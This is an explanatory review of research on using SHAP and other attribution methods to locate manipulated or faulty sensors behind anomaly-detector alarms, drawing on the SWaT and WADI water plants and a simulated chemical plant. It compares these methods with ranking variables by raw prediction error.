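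An attacker who gets into a plant's control system can falsify a sensor reading and make the controls themselves cause damage. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses an attack that fixes a tank's level reading at a constant low value, which makes the tank overflow. The overflow then causes abnormal but correct readings on other instruments, and a useful method has to rank the falsified gauge above those instruments.

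Before 2024, there was little evidence that attributions could locate a manipulated sensor. *E-SFD* (Hwang and Lee, 2021) used SHAP with an LSTM detector but, according to Fung and colleagues, measured its accuracy on only two attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai ranked variables by their detector's prediction error and found the right one among the top few in eight of ten attacks, but the dataset they used contains 32 attacks.

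### The plants and the attacks

Two of the three datasets in the 2024 study come from real water systems in Singapore, a treatment plant (SWaT) and a distribution network (WADI). Their operators ran each system normally, then attacked it repeatedly and recorded what they had manipulated and when. Researchers can use these records to check an attribution against the known cause, which Bento and colleagues couldn't do with the bank's fraud model.

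SWaT has 32 attacks and WADI has 15. Some attacks alter several variables at once, and Fung and colleagues counted each altered variable separately, which gave 43 manipulations in SWaT and 24 in WADI. The false values are between 0.06 and 91 standard deviations from the variable's normal average, so some are well within the normal range.

The third dataset comes from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant. The researchers shifted its sensor and actuator values by two to five standard deviations. Of 100 simulated manipulations, 11 made the simulator shut down, leaving 89. The three datasets together contain 156 manipulations.

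### From an alarm to a ranking

The researchers trained three kinds of detector on normal data: a convolutional network (CNN), a GRU and an LSTM. Each takes the last 50 readings of every sensor and actuator and predicts the next ones. The detector averages the squared prediction errors over all the variables and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. In the held-out normal data used for validation, 0.05% exceeded the threshold. If the plant takes a reading every second, that rate means about 43 false alarms a day, and SHAP would produce a ranking for each.

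The simplest way to locate the cause is to rank the variables by their prediction errors. This raw-error ranking requires almost no extra computation, because the detector has already calculated the errors.

SHAP explains one output at a time, but these detectors predict every variable. Following earlier work, Fung and colleagues chose the variable with the largest prediction error and used SHAP to explain its prediction. This variable may be an unmanipulated one reacting to the attack. SHAP can still identify the manipulated variable if its false readings influenced the prediction.

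To score a method, the researchers sorted the variables by attribution, divided the manipulated variable's position by the number of variables, and averaged the result over all the attacks. This score, AvgRank, runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In a plant with 50 variables, a score of 0.2 means the manipulated one comes tenth on average. Random ranking would score about 0.5.

In a preliminary test, the researchers took a normal input, treated the detector's prediction for it as the correct answer, and then altered one variable by two standard deviations. With the CNN for SWaT, SHAP ranked the altered variable 2.6th on average, compared with 16.4th for raw error. But the alteration was the only source of error, and the rest of the plant didn't react to it.

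### Results at the moment of the alarm

SHAP, the saliency map and LEMNA, the three methods that had done best in the preliminary test, all did worse than raw error when Fung and colleagues used the 50 readings before each alarm. The saliency map multiplies each reading by the gradient of the detector's error. LEMNA, which was designed for security models, fits a simpler model to altered copies of the input.

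| Method | CNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.171 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.193 | 0.214 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.221 | 0.248 |

With 50 variables, an operator using SHAP would have to inspect two or three more instruments on average before reaching the right one. The scores cover only the attacks each model detected. The GRU detected 86, the CNN 103 and the LSTM 113, so the GRU's better scores may partly reflect an easier set of attacks.

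The averages also hide large differences between attacks. Raw error ranked the manipulated variable first in 24–39% of detected attacks, depending on the detector, but outside the top ten in about a third. A few well-chosen examples could therefore make a method look much better than it is. *ASTRO* (2026), for instance, presents a SHAP plot of a single attack window as confirmation that its model located the attack correctly.

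### Too early and too late

The poor results come partly from timing. Suppose a tank's level is 40 cm and its outflow is 20 litres a minute. A simple detector predicts that the level will stay the same for the next second and that the outflow in litres a minute will be half the level in centimetres. An attacker then changes the reported level to 80 cm. SHAP's baseline for the level is the normal 40 cm.

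| | When the first false reading arrives | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Latest level in the detector's input | 40 | 80 |
| Level: predicted, reported | 40, 80 | 80, 80 |
| Outflow: predicted, reported | 20, 20 | 40, 20 |
| Variable with the largest error | Level | Outflow |
| SHAP attribution to the level | 0 | 20 |

At first, raw error correctly points to the level gauge. SHAP gives the gauge no attribution, because the detector made its prediction from normal readings. One second later, raw error points to the healthy outflow meter, but SHAP attributes the bad outflow prediction to the false level reading. As the attack continues, the controls may respond to the false level by closing the inlet. Other readings then become abnormal, and SHAP may give them some of the attribution.

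SWaT's attack 10 shows the same problem with a real detector. The attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, to 16, which shut down the plant's reverse-osmosis process. The error on AIT504 alone was too small to set off the GRU's alarm. The alarm sounded more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted.

An input window that ends when this attack starts contains only normal data. A window that ends at the alarm contains 50 seconds of false readings, but by then many other variables have drifted from their expected values. The best window probably starts when the attack does, so it contains the false readings and as little of the plant's reaction as possible.

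The results for all detected attacks show a similar pattern. In each cell below, the SHAP score comes first and the raw-error score second.

| Time from attack to alarm | CNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 seconds | 0.279, 0.253 | 0.207, 0.205 | 0.233, 0.200 |
| 50–99 seconds | 0.113, 0.228 | 0.071, 0.101 | 0.105, 0.104 |
| 100 seconds or more | 0.182, 0.095 | 0.220, 0.087 | 0.211, 0.149 |

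SHAP did best when the alarm sounded after 50–99 seconds, but only 9 to 12 attacks per detector fell in that range. Raw error followed a different pattern and did well on late alarms, possibly because some of them sound only when the manipulated variable itself departs from its prediction.

Each row covers different attacks, so timing alone might not explain the differences. Fung and colleagues therefore recalculated the attributions for the same attacks, using a window that started with each attack. They also did this for attacks the detectors had missed.

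| Method | Detected attacks: CNN, GRU, LSTM | Missed attacks: CNN, GRU, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.164, 0.146, 0.177 | 0.334, 0.352, 0.379 |
| SHAP | 0.167, 0.139, 0.171 | 0.172, 0.184, 0.195 |
| Saliency map | 0.164, 0.150, 0.192 | 0.180, 0.186, 0.178 |
| LEMNA | 0.112, 0.083, 0.107 | 0.106, 0.136, 0.111 |

The better window improved SHAP's scores with all three detectors, but only enough to roughly match raw error on detected attacks. The two never differed by more than 0.007, less than half a place in a list of 50 variables. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods outperform raw error at this timing, but only LEMNA clearly did.

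LEMNA's advantage also depended on the kind of attack. When the attacker manipulated a single variable, LEMNA scored about 0.07 and SHAP about 0.15 (lower is better). LEMNA did slightly worse than SHAP when the attacker manipulated several variables at once, scoring about 0.25 compared with 0.23–0.24.

### Why operators can't use the better window

The researchers knew when each attack started because the datasets record it, but an operator knows only when the alarm sounded. The operator couldn't estimate the start time by counting back a fixed interval from the alarm, because the delay varies too much. Roughly half of the detected attacks set off an alarm within 50 seconds, and most of the others took at least 100 seconds.

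If the alarm came early, the operator could wait for more false readings, but if it came late, they would have to search the plant's stored records for the start of the attack. Trying several windows would produce several rankings, with no obvious way to tell which was right.

*TGTV* (2026), which covers faults in drone telemetry, instead divides the record into time segments and calculates Shapley values over the whole fault. This avoids choosing one short window, but the calculation is only possible once the fault has ended. *ShaTS* (2025) and *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) change other parts of the calculation, and both include tests on SWaT.

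SHAP's advantage over raw error was clearest on the attacks the detector missed, where SHAP scored 0.172–0.195 and raw error scored 0.334–0.379 (lower is better). The detector missed these attacks because its errors were small, and small errors are also a poor basis for ranking sensors. SHAP did about as well on missed attacks as on detected ones.

To benefit from this, an operator has to know from another source that an attack took place and roughly when. Investigators could know both after an accident. If a tank has overflowed without an alarm, for example, they can examine the records from just before its level began to rise. Fung and colleagues recommend using attributions in this kind of later analysis as well as in real time.

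### Sensors, valves and pumps

The results also depended heavily on the type of component. These scores are ranges across the three detectors. They cover all 156 manipulations, with the window starting at the attack.

| Manipulated component | SHAP | Raw error |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous actuator | 0.039–0.059 | 0.306–0.385 |
| Sensor | 0.149–0.181 | 0.152–0.162 |
| On-off actuator | 0.275–0.333 | 0.330–0.361 |

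A valve that can open to any position between 0 and 100% is a continuous actuator. If it were manipulated, SHAP would rank it second or third among 50 variables, while raw error would rank it 15th or lower. Fung and colleagues suggest that attribution methods can detect the relationship between an actuator and the sensors that respond to it. If an attacker opens a valve, the detector predicts more flow, and SHAP can trace that prediction back to the valve.

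Part of the difference may come from the datasets rather than the type of component. The simulated plant's actuators are mostly continuous, while many of SWaT's are on-off pumps and valves. SHAP may have worked better on the simulator.

Manipulated on-off actuators are harder to locate, probably because the methods treat their two states as ordinary numbers. Suppose the data record an open valve as 1 and a closed one as 0, and the valve is normally open 90% of the time. Its average is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so an attacker who holds it open moves the recorded value only a third of a standard deviation from the average. With the average as the baseline, the valve will tend to get a small attribution, even if holding it open floods a tank.

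Small manipulations were generally harder to locate. The correlation between SHAP's score and the logarithm of the manipulation's size was between −0.50 and −0.60, so larger changes went with better rankings. Unfortunately, operators are also most likely to notice large changes without help.

### Whether a perfect detector would help

SHAP's results might have been better if the detectors had been more accurate. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026) removes detector error by assuming an ideal classifier. For any set of readings $S$, its $v(S)$ is the logarithm of the readings' probability under an attack divided by their probability in normal operation.

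If the sensors are independent, these probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. Adding sensor $i$ to any group then changes the total by the same amount:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = v(\{i\})$$

The Shapley value averages this difference over all the groups, so it equals $v(\{i\})$. Checking each sensor on its own therefore leads to the same decisions. With 20 sensors, this takes 20 calculations instead of about a million.

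Sensors in a plant are rarely independent, and the theoretical results for dependent sensors are mixed. Fang and Blum studied two strongly correlated sensors, with an attacker who could add a constant to the first. Using the Shapley value led to fewer mistakes than the single-sensor test when the correlation was positive and more when it was negative. Plants have both kinds of correlation. The readings of two gauges on the same tank rise together, but when a pump moves water from one tank to another, one level falls as the other rises.

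An earlier paper, *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025), used a different classifier and found a case in which the Shapley value could flag a healthy sensor when the attacker had altered only the sensor correlated with it.

The theory doesn't justify checking each sensor separately in a real plant. Fung and colleagues also tested two statistical detectors that model each variable on its own. Ranking by their anomaly scores gave AvgRanks of 0.383 and 0.304, much worse than ranking by the neural networks' errors. Because these detectors don't model the relationships between variables, they can score an unusual flow as anomalous even when it is the normal response to an open valve.

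### Combining the methods

Because raw error and the attribution methods had different strengths, the researchers combined them. Their ensemble adds the scores from raw error, the saliency map and LEMNA. For sensors, the three scores have equal weight. For actuators, the saliency map and LEMNA have more:

$$s = s_{\text{raw}} + \beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}})$$

The ensemble outperformed its individual components at most points in time. It located the manipulated variable best with $\beta = 2.5$ and a window ending 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. An operator can use that timing because it doesn't require knowing when the attack started.

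The researchers seem to have chosen these settings using the same attacks they reported results on, so the ensemble may do less well in another plant. The ensemble also leaves out SHAP, so its success doesn't show that SHAP is useful.

### What operators would find useful

Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. They showed them a sample list of suspect variables for a SWaT attack and asked how useful such lists would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The lists varied in length and in the chance that they would omit the manipulated variable. The average ratings were as follows, with the chance of omission in brackets.

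| Variables shown, out of 34 | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 variables, which always includes the right one, scored only 2.43. The participants wanted help narrowing the search, but they were willing to look at 10 or 20 variables if the list was reliable. One preferred shorter lists because investigating wrong suggestions takes work. Three mentioned the time they already lose to false alarms.

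The medium error rates roughly match the ensemble's performance on SWaT with the LSTM, and the high ones match raw error's performance at the moment of the alarm. SHAP did worse than raw error at that moment, so these operators would probably have found it slightly useful at best. The ratings are only a rough guide because there were so few participants and the display was invented.

There is better evidence that operators need this kind of help. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* and found that they often struggled with tasks after detection, such as diagnosing an alarm. AI-based detectors were not in common use, partly because of limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology.

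### Accidental faults

In an additional experiment on the simulated plant, Fung and colleagues deliberately shifted sensor readings by two standard deviations in three ways. They presented two of these, an offset and a ramp, as stealthier attacks, but a miscalibrated or drifting sensor could produce the same readings. The ranges below cover the three detectors, with attributions calculated at the time of the alarm.

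| Manipulation | Similar fault | Average time to alarm | SHAP | Raw error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | Stuck sensor | 174–242 s | 0.174–0.223 | 0.064–0.087 |
| Constant offset | Miscalibration | 571–1,132 s | 0.377–0.472 | 0.102–0.151 |
| Steady ramp | Drift | 1,090–1,316 s | 0.362–0.464 | 0.072–0.147 |

For the offset and the ramp, SHAP was not much better than a random ranking, while raw error still did well. This is the study's most relevant evidence for an engineer worried about ageing instruments, and it favours the simpler method. But it rests on only five cases, because the researchers kept only cases that all three detectors caught in all three forms.

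Real faults may also take longer to detect, because a sensor that freezes usually keeps its last, plausible value, while the simulated constant value jumps away from the normal reading. But the simulation covered only sensors that influence the chemical process. If a sensor that nothing depends on fails, the rest of the plant won't react, so a late window should cause fewer problems.

Before engineers began using SHAP to locate manipulated sensors, they knew that one faulty sensor can make others look faulty. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) calls this "smearing-out" and describes it as a weakness of contribution plots, an older tool for estimating how much each sensor contributed to an alarm.

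Few studies have tested SHAP on accidental sensor faults. Hwang and Lee's paper has "explainable sensor fault detection" in its title, but they used HAI, a testbed dataset whose anomalies are attack scenarios (Shin and Lee, *Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest*). Hwang and Lee's two cases are therefore evidence about attacks.

*One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (2024) simulated faults in the HAI data by adding 0.2 bar to a pressure sensor and 1°C to a temperature sensor. Its model learns to predict hidden sensors from the others, so it can estimate a sensor's value without using that sensor's faulty reading. The model detected both faults without SHAP, so it is a natural baseline for any SHAP-based method.

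In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish attacks from other anomalies at a research reactor at Purdue University. They trained recurrent networks to predict eight reactor signals and looked for replay attacks, in which an intruder substitutes earlier recordings for current readings. A modified version of SHAP helped to trace the falsified signals. They report over 93% accuracy in detecting the attacks, with less than 1% false positives. To separate attacks from ordinary anomalies, the system combined SHAP with rules about how the signals should relate to one another.

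*Diagnostic Digital Twin for Anomaly Detection in Floating Offshore Wind Energy* (Stadtmann and Rasheed, 2024) used SHAP on real faults in a wind turbine, though not specifically in its sensors. The data covered a year from Zefyros, a floating turbine off Norway. For each of six temperatures, a neural network estimated the normal value from all six temperatures, plus the air temperature and rotor speed. When a measured temperature differed too much from the estimate, SHAP showed which inputs had influenced the estimate most.

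They also compared the attributions with those from normal operation. If several inputs contribute but none contributes more than usual, the estimate is probably sound and the measured temperature is the problem. This check addresses a weakness in the method used on the water plants, where SHAP explains only the prediction, even when the error is in the reading the detector compares with it.

The system detected an anomaly hours before the turbine failed. But the turbine's status codes record only when a fault started and how long it lasted, not which component caused it, so the researchers can't use them to confirm SHAP's diagnosis. They would need repair records that name the failed part to score the diagnosis as Fung and colleagues scored theirs.

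## Changing how Shapley values treat time: tests on a water-treatment plant

SHAP's weak results on SWaT may come from how it handles time series rather than from Shapley values themselves. Ordinary SHAP calculates an attribution for each reading, and analysts then add these up for each sensor. It also replaces the readings it leaves out with background values that may not fit what the rest of the plant is doing. Two later papers each change one of these steps and test the result on the SWaT attacks.

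### Grouping the readings first

*ShaTS* (2025) describes a method of the same name that groups the readings before calculating Shapley values. During the calculation, the method either keeps all the readings in a group or replaces them all.

The detector in its tests is an LSTM that takes ten seconds of data at a time. SWaT records 51 sensors and actuators, but seven never changed, which left 44. Nineteen of these have discrete states, such as open and closed, and the researchers gave each state its own column of zeros and ones. That made 69 columns, or 690 inputs over ten seconds.

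| Grouping | Players | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SHAP) | 690 | A 208-digit number |
| By sensor or actuator | 44 | About 18 trillion |
| By time step | 10 | 1,024 |
| By plant stage | 6 | 64 |

Grouping by sensor also keeps the columns for one valve together. Ordinary SHAP can replace a valve's "open" column without replacing its "closed" column, which may produce an input where the valve is both open and closed.

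To remove a group, ShaTS replaces its readings with those from each of 500 background windows in turn and averages the detector's outputs. Even with 44 players there are too many combinations to try, so it takes a sample. For player $i$, it draws random sets of other players separately for each size $j$, from no other players to all of them. It averages the player's effect within each size and then across sizes:

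$$\phi_i \approx \frac{a_0 + a_1 + \dots + a_{n-1}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, and $a_j$ is the average change in the detector's output when player $i$ joins one of the sampled sets of size $j$. The method draws more large sets than small ones, with the number of sets of size $j$ roughly proportional to $(j+1)^{2/3}$, unless there are too few different sets of that size.

The researchers allowed up to 20 sets per player in the game, which gives up to 120 for each of the six stages and 880 for each of the 44 sensors. A stage has only 32 possible sets of other stages, so the stage-level calculation covers them all and has no sampling error. The sensor-level calculation has to sample, because each sensor has nearly 9 trillion possible sets of other sensors.

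Grouping still allows impossible records. If ShaTS replaces a pump's whole ten-second trace, the replacement looks normal on its own, but it may show the pump running while the flow meter next to it reads zero.

### Where grouping helped

The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. For each one, the researchers calculated every component's share of the total attribution and averaged it over the attack. SWaT's labels start with letters for the component type (P for pump, MV for valve, LIT for level gauge, FIT for flow meter), and the first digit is the plant stage.

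| Attack | Manipulated | Top component, ShaTS | Top component, ordinary SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P102 | P102, 82.1% | P102, 11.6% |
| 7 | LIT301 | LIT301, 47.7% | P206, 8.2% |
| 19 | AIT504 | AIT504, 91.7% | AIT201, 17.9% |
| 1 | MV101 | LIT101, 31.4% | FIT101, 16.6% |
| 17 | MV303 | MV301, 40.7% | P101, 10.1% |
| 30 | LIT101, P101, MV201 | P102, 91.6% | P102, 11.3% |

In the attack on pump P102, ordinary SHAP and ShaTS both ranked the right pump first, so ShaTS only made the result clearer. In attacks 7 and 19, ShaTS changed which component ranked first. Ordinary SHAP put a healthy component first in both, although in attack 19 the manipulated chemical sensor was only a tenth of a percentage point behind.

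In attack 1, ShaTS didn't identify valve MV101 and instead ranked a level gauge, a flow meter and a pressure sensor highest. The first two are in the same stage as the valve, and ShaTS gave that stage 60.1% when the researchers grouped by stage. An engineer would have gone to the right part of the plant but would still have had to find the valve. Ordinary SHAP also ranked that stage first, with 33.6%.

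Attack 30 is more worrying because the attacker manipulated three components, but ShaTS gave 91.6% to a fourth, P102. In attack 26, P102 also received 88.0%, although the attacker had manipulated P101 and a level gauge. P102 therefore ranked first with a very large share in three attacks, only one of which was on P102. The detector may have learned to associate unusual activity at this pump with attacks in general. A share of 90% measures how much a component contributed to the detector's output, not the probability that the component was attacked.

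The paper reports that ShaTS identified a manipulated component in 14 of the 21 attacks and ordinary SHAP in 6, but its list of top-ranked components shows 13 and 5. At the level of stages, the counts are 19 and 8. One failure was unavoidable because attack 4 targeted valve MV504, which isn't among the 51 recorded components.

Grouping may not explain all of the difference. KernelSHAP, the version of ordinary SHAP in the test, sampled 3,428 combinations for 690 players, or about five per player. ShaTS, as the paper describes it, sampled up to 880 for each of 44 players. Some of the scatter in the ordinary SHAP attributions could be sampling error that more samples would have reduced.

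The detector's task was also easier than in the earlier SWaT study, because it learned from labelled attacks, while the earlier detectors learned only from normal data. The researchers cut the record into stretches of 1,000 seconds and used the last fifth of each for testing, so parts of the same attack could end up in both the training and the test data. Few plants have labelled attacks to learn from, and a new kind of attack might produce less tidy attributions.

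### Dating the start of an attack

Grouping by time step may help with the timing problem, since an operator who knew when the false readings began could choose a better window. Nine of the detected attacks started or ended within the test data. As the window moved into an attack, ShaTS concentrated the attribution on the latest seconds, which were the false ones. At the end of attack 1, the detector kept raising the alarm as long as one anomalous second remained in the window, and ShaTS gave almost all the attribution to that second.

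A ten-second window can show when an attack began only if the alarm sounds within ten seconds of the start. Many of the alarms in the earlier study came more than 100 seconds after the attack began, too late for a window that short. Lengthening the window adds little computing time when the players are sensors, because there are still 44 of them. In tests with windows of up to 60 seconds, ShaTS took about the same time throughout, while KernelSHAP soon exceeded the one second available before the next reading as the window grew.

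### Replacements that fit the rest of the plant

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) changes the baseline. Instead of drawing replacement values from normal operation at large, it looks for times when the rest of the plant was in a similar state. For each sensor in a suspect window, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the sensor's own readings aside and keep those of all the other sensors.
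2. Compress what remains into a few numbers, so that minor fluctuations don't dominate the comparison. One version uses a variational autoencoder with eight numbers. Another uses UMAP, a method for mapping data into fewer dimensions, with ten.
3. Find the three normal windows that are closest on those numbers.
4. Copy the sensor's readings from each of these windows into the suspect window, leaving the other sensors as they are.
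5. Run the detector on the three edited windows and average the fall in the anomaly score.

If $f$ is the anomaly score, $W$ the suspect window and $W^{(k)}$ the window with sensor $j$'s readings copied from neighbour $k$, the attribution is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{k=1}^{3} \bigl[f(W) - f(W^{(k)})\bigr].$$

In the earlier example, two gauges measure one tank, and the anomaly score is the gap between their readings. Both should read 5, but gauge 2 has failed and reads 0. To test gauge 2, the method replaces its reading with one from normal times when gauge 1 read 5. Gauge 2 also read 5 then, so the replacement removes the whole gap. To test gauge 1, the method replaces its reading with one from normal times when gauge 2 read 0. Gauge 1 also read 0 then, so this replacement removes the whole gap too. Both gauges therefore get the same attribution, 5.

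A third gauge breaks the tie. Suppose it correctly reads 5, and the score becomes the sum of the gaps between all three pairs, which is 10. Replacing gauge 2's reading with 5, the value the other two imply, reduces the score to 0. When the method tests gauge 1, the remaining readings are 0 and 5, so the closest normal state is 2.5 on every gauge. Putting 2.5 in gauge 1 leaves the score at 10, so the healthy gauge gets no blame. The method needs enough healthy sensors to infer what the faulty one should have read. It could work less well once the whole plant has reacted to an attack, or when the plant enters a normal state that the stored data don't cover.

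The paper proves a limit on how far this attribution can differ from one that ignores the other sensors. If the score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the sensor's trace, the two attributions differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the distribution of the sensor's normal values overall and the distribution of its normal values given the other readings. For a sensor unrelated to all the others, these distributions are the same, so the attributions are equal. The proof doesn't establish which attribution is better at identifying a faulty or attacked sensor.

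The method also replaces one sensor at a time while keeping all the others in place, so its attributions aren't Shapley values, which average over every combination of sensors. It needs far fewer detector runs (153 for 51 sensors), but it undervalues inputs that carry the same information. Zhao and colleagues, who developed TempShap, measured this with two nearly identical inputs. Removing one at a time gave the pair about half the correct credit, because the remaining input always supplied the missing information. Shapley values gave the pair 104% of the correct credit.

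### Results for conditional attribution

The researchers scored each method by the share of manipulated components that it ranked in the top three, averaged over 36 SWaT attacks. All the detectors learned only from normal data, and each input was a window of 50 readings from 51 sensors.

| Method | Share in top 3 | Share in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.196 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 |
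| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| Conditional, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.638 |
| Conditional, autoencoder | 0.537 | 0.694 |

The autoencoder version also beat ShaTS with each of the four other detectors tested, by 8 to 9 percentage points. ShaTS did far better than KernelSHAP with every detector, so grouping seems to help even without labelled attacks to learn from.

KernelSHAP's scores are suspiciously low. Picking three of the 51 components at random would do slightly better. On a second dataset, from a computing cluster with ten variables, it scored 0.311, almost exactly what guessing would give. In the earlier study on industrial plants, SHAP was clearly better than chance. With 2,550 readings as players, KernelSHAP may have had too few samples to produce a meaningful ranking, which would make the other methods look better by comparison.

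More seriously, the comparison leaves out the ranking by raw error, which beat SHAP at the moment of the alarm in the earlier study. Until someone compares that ranking with conditional attribution on the same attacks, an operator can't tell whether conditional attribution is worth the extra work.

The method takes about 22 seconds per window on SWaT. In the same measurements, ShaTS took 21.8 seconds and KernelSHAP took 18.7. The ShaTS researchers had found their method faster than KernelSHAP and usually below one second, but they used shorter windows and different hardware. An operator could wait 22 seconds for an explanation after an alarm, but a method that slow could not explain every new reading from a plant that takes one each second.

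The autoencoder version put none of the manipulated components in its top three in 14 of the 36 attacks. In six of those 14, including the attack on the unrecorded valve, it put none in its top ten either. It did worse when the attacker manipulated several components at once. At least 12 attacks were of this kind, and the method put none of the manipulated components in its top three in six of those 12, compared with eight of the other 24. One would expect this from replacing sensors one at a time, though the numbers are small.

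Attack 36 targeted the level gauge LIT101, which missed the top ten in the overall ranking. But a separate score for how early and how consistently the right component appeared in the top three was 0.716 out of 1. This suggests that LIT101 ranked high for much of the attack, when an operator checking the ranking would have seen it, and that other sensors outweighed it overall.

The two methods fail on different attacks. The autoencoder version found valve MV101 in attack 1, which ShaTS had missed in its own paper. But it missed the chemical sensor AIT504 in attack 19, to which ShaTS had given 91.7%. The methods were tested with different detectors, so these cases don't show which is better.

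Shorter windows gave somewhat better results. The share in the top three was 0.592 with five readings and 0.287 with 500. This fits the earlier finding that a long stretch of data after an attack begins contains more of the plant's reaction.

The paper also includes one of the few tests on accidental faults. The researchers took data from a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors and added spikes, constant shifts, noise, slow drift, clipping at a limit and sudden drops to zero. They report that the method consistently found the altered sensors, and that process engineers agreed with its diagnosis in nearly all the real anomalies they examined. These results are encouraging but hard to assess, because the furnace data are confidential and the paper gives no scores for the tests.

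### Other choices of player

Researchers have also redesigned SHAP for classification and forecasting. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, reduce the game to two players: the readings inside a short window and all those outside it. With $x$ as the actual series and $b$ as the baseline series, the window's Shapley value is

$$\phi(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x) - f(b_w, x_{\bar w}) + f(x_w, b_{\bar w}) - f(b)\bigr],$$

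where $w$ marks the readings inside the window and $\bar w$ those outside. The first difference is what the window adds when it arrives second, and the other is what it adds when it arrives first. The program slides the window along the series, repeats the calculation, and gives each reading the average from the windows that contain it. "Exact" here refers to each two-player game. The averages for the individual readings aren't the Shapley values of a game in which every reading is a player.

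TempShap goes to the other extreme and treats every reading of every variable as a player. It also changes the payoff to the negative squared error of the forecast, so a positive attribution means that a reading made the forecast more accurate and a negative one means that it made the forecast worse. This might help find bad readings, but only afterwards, because the calculation needs the actual outcome to explain a forecast.

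SHAPformer avoids replacement values. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer while hiding each part of its input with a 50% chance, so the model can forecast from any subset. Removing a player only requires setting the model's attention to it to zero. The players are the seven previous days of the series plus six or seven other variables, such as temperature. With 13 players there are 8,192 combinations, few enough to run them all.

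| Method | Players | Reported computing time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP | One window and everything outside it | 0.06–6 s for 30 series, depending on the baseline | Clean, one variable |
| TempShap | Every reading | 0.5 s for a test with 192 readings per input | Clean |
| SHAPformer | Seven days and 6–7 other variables | 0.60–0.73 s per forecast on real data, 21.9 s on simulated data | Clean |

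SHAPformer's sub-second times are for electricity demand and price data. The simulated data needed a larger model and one more player, which doubles the number of combinations. On the demand data, SHAPformer took 3.5 hours to train, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary transformer, although its forecasts were only about 1% less accurate. Because the method treats a whole day as one player, it can't identify a bad reading within that day.

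No one has tried any of the three on attacked or faulty inputs. Hertel and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way could ignore readings known to be bad. That seems plausible, but someone would first have to identify those readings.

### Tests with known answers

On SWaT, researchers know which component the attacker manipulated, but not which readings the detector used. To test faithfulness separately, they build artificial series in which they know the answer.

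Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran an influential early test of attribution methods for time series in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated noise for 50 variables over 50 time steps, then added 1 to a chosen block of readings for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained networks to tell the classes apart, kept those with over 95% accuracy, and measured how much of the attribution fell inside the block and how much of the block it covered. The methods included DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and a sampling estimate of Shapley values.

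The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right variables. If one variable mattered at a time step, nearly all the variables at that step got high attributions. In a plant, operators would know when something went wrong but not which sensor to check.

Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring time steps and variables separately. Their method first hides each time step in turn and measures how much the attribution map changes. Then, only for the steps that matter, it hides each variable in turn and measures the change again. It multiplies the two changes to get the new attribution. In one test, this raised the combined precision and coverage score for simple gradients from 0.331 to 0.399. DeepSHAP without this method scored 0.344.

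Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the planted block may not be the right answer, because a network can classify the series from only part of the block or from something outside it. An attribution that correctly shows what the network used would then score lower. The constant shift also lets a network succeed by using averages, without learning anything about order in time.

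They therefore built series that a network can classify only by learning how at least two variables change over time. They scored attributions by corrupting the readings ranked highest and lowest and recording how the output changed, much as Fan and colleagues later did on hospital models. They also included random corruption in the training so that the network would be familiar with corrupted inputs.

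Le Nguyen and Ifrim avoid the objection by using a hand-written program instead of a trained network. The program counts the cycles in two stretches of a wave, adds the frequencies, and checks whether the total exceeds 60. Because they wrote it, they know what it uses. The test showed how much the attributions depend on the baseline. A similarity of 1 means perfect agreement with the right answer, and a negative similarity means that the attributions tend to point the wrong way.

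| Baseline for TSHAP | Similarity to the right answer |
|---|---|
| All zeros | −0.174 |
| Average of the training series | 0.708 |
| All the training series, one by one | 0.906 |
| A series designed to sit at the threshold | 0.911 |

The zero baseline did badly because every wave adds something when compared with a signal of zeros, whereas the correct attributions explain why a series falls above or below 60, so a slow wave counts against exceeding the threshold. When the researchers had the program output the total frequency and measured it from zero, the same baseline scored 0.922.

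Hertel and colleagues applied SHAP to the formula that generated their artificial data and treated the result as the correct attributions. SHAPformer's average error was 0.016, compared with 0.049 to 0.063 for three other SHAP methods. But those methods were explaining an ordinary transformer, which may have learned something different from the same data, so their attributions could be faithful to that model and still disagree with the formula.

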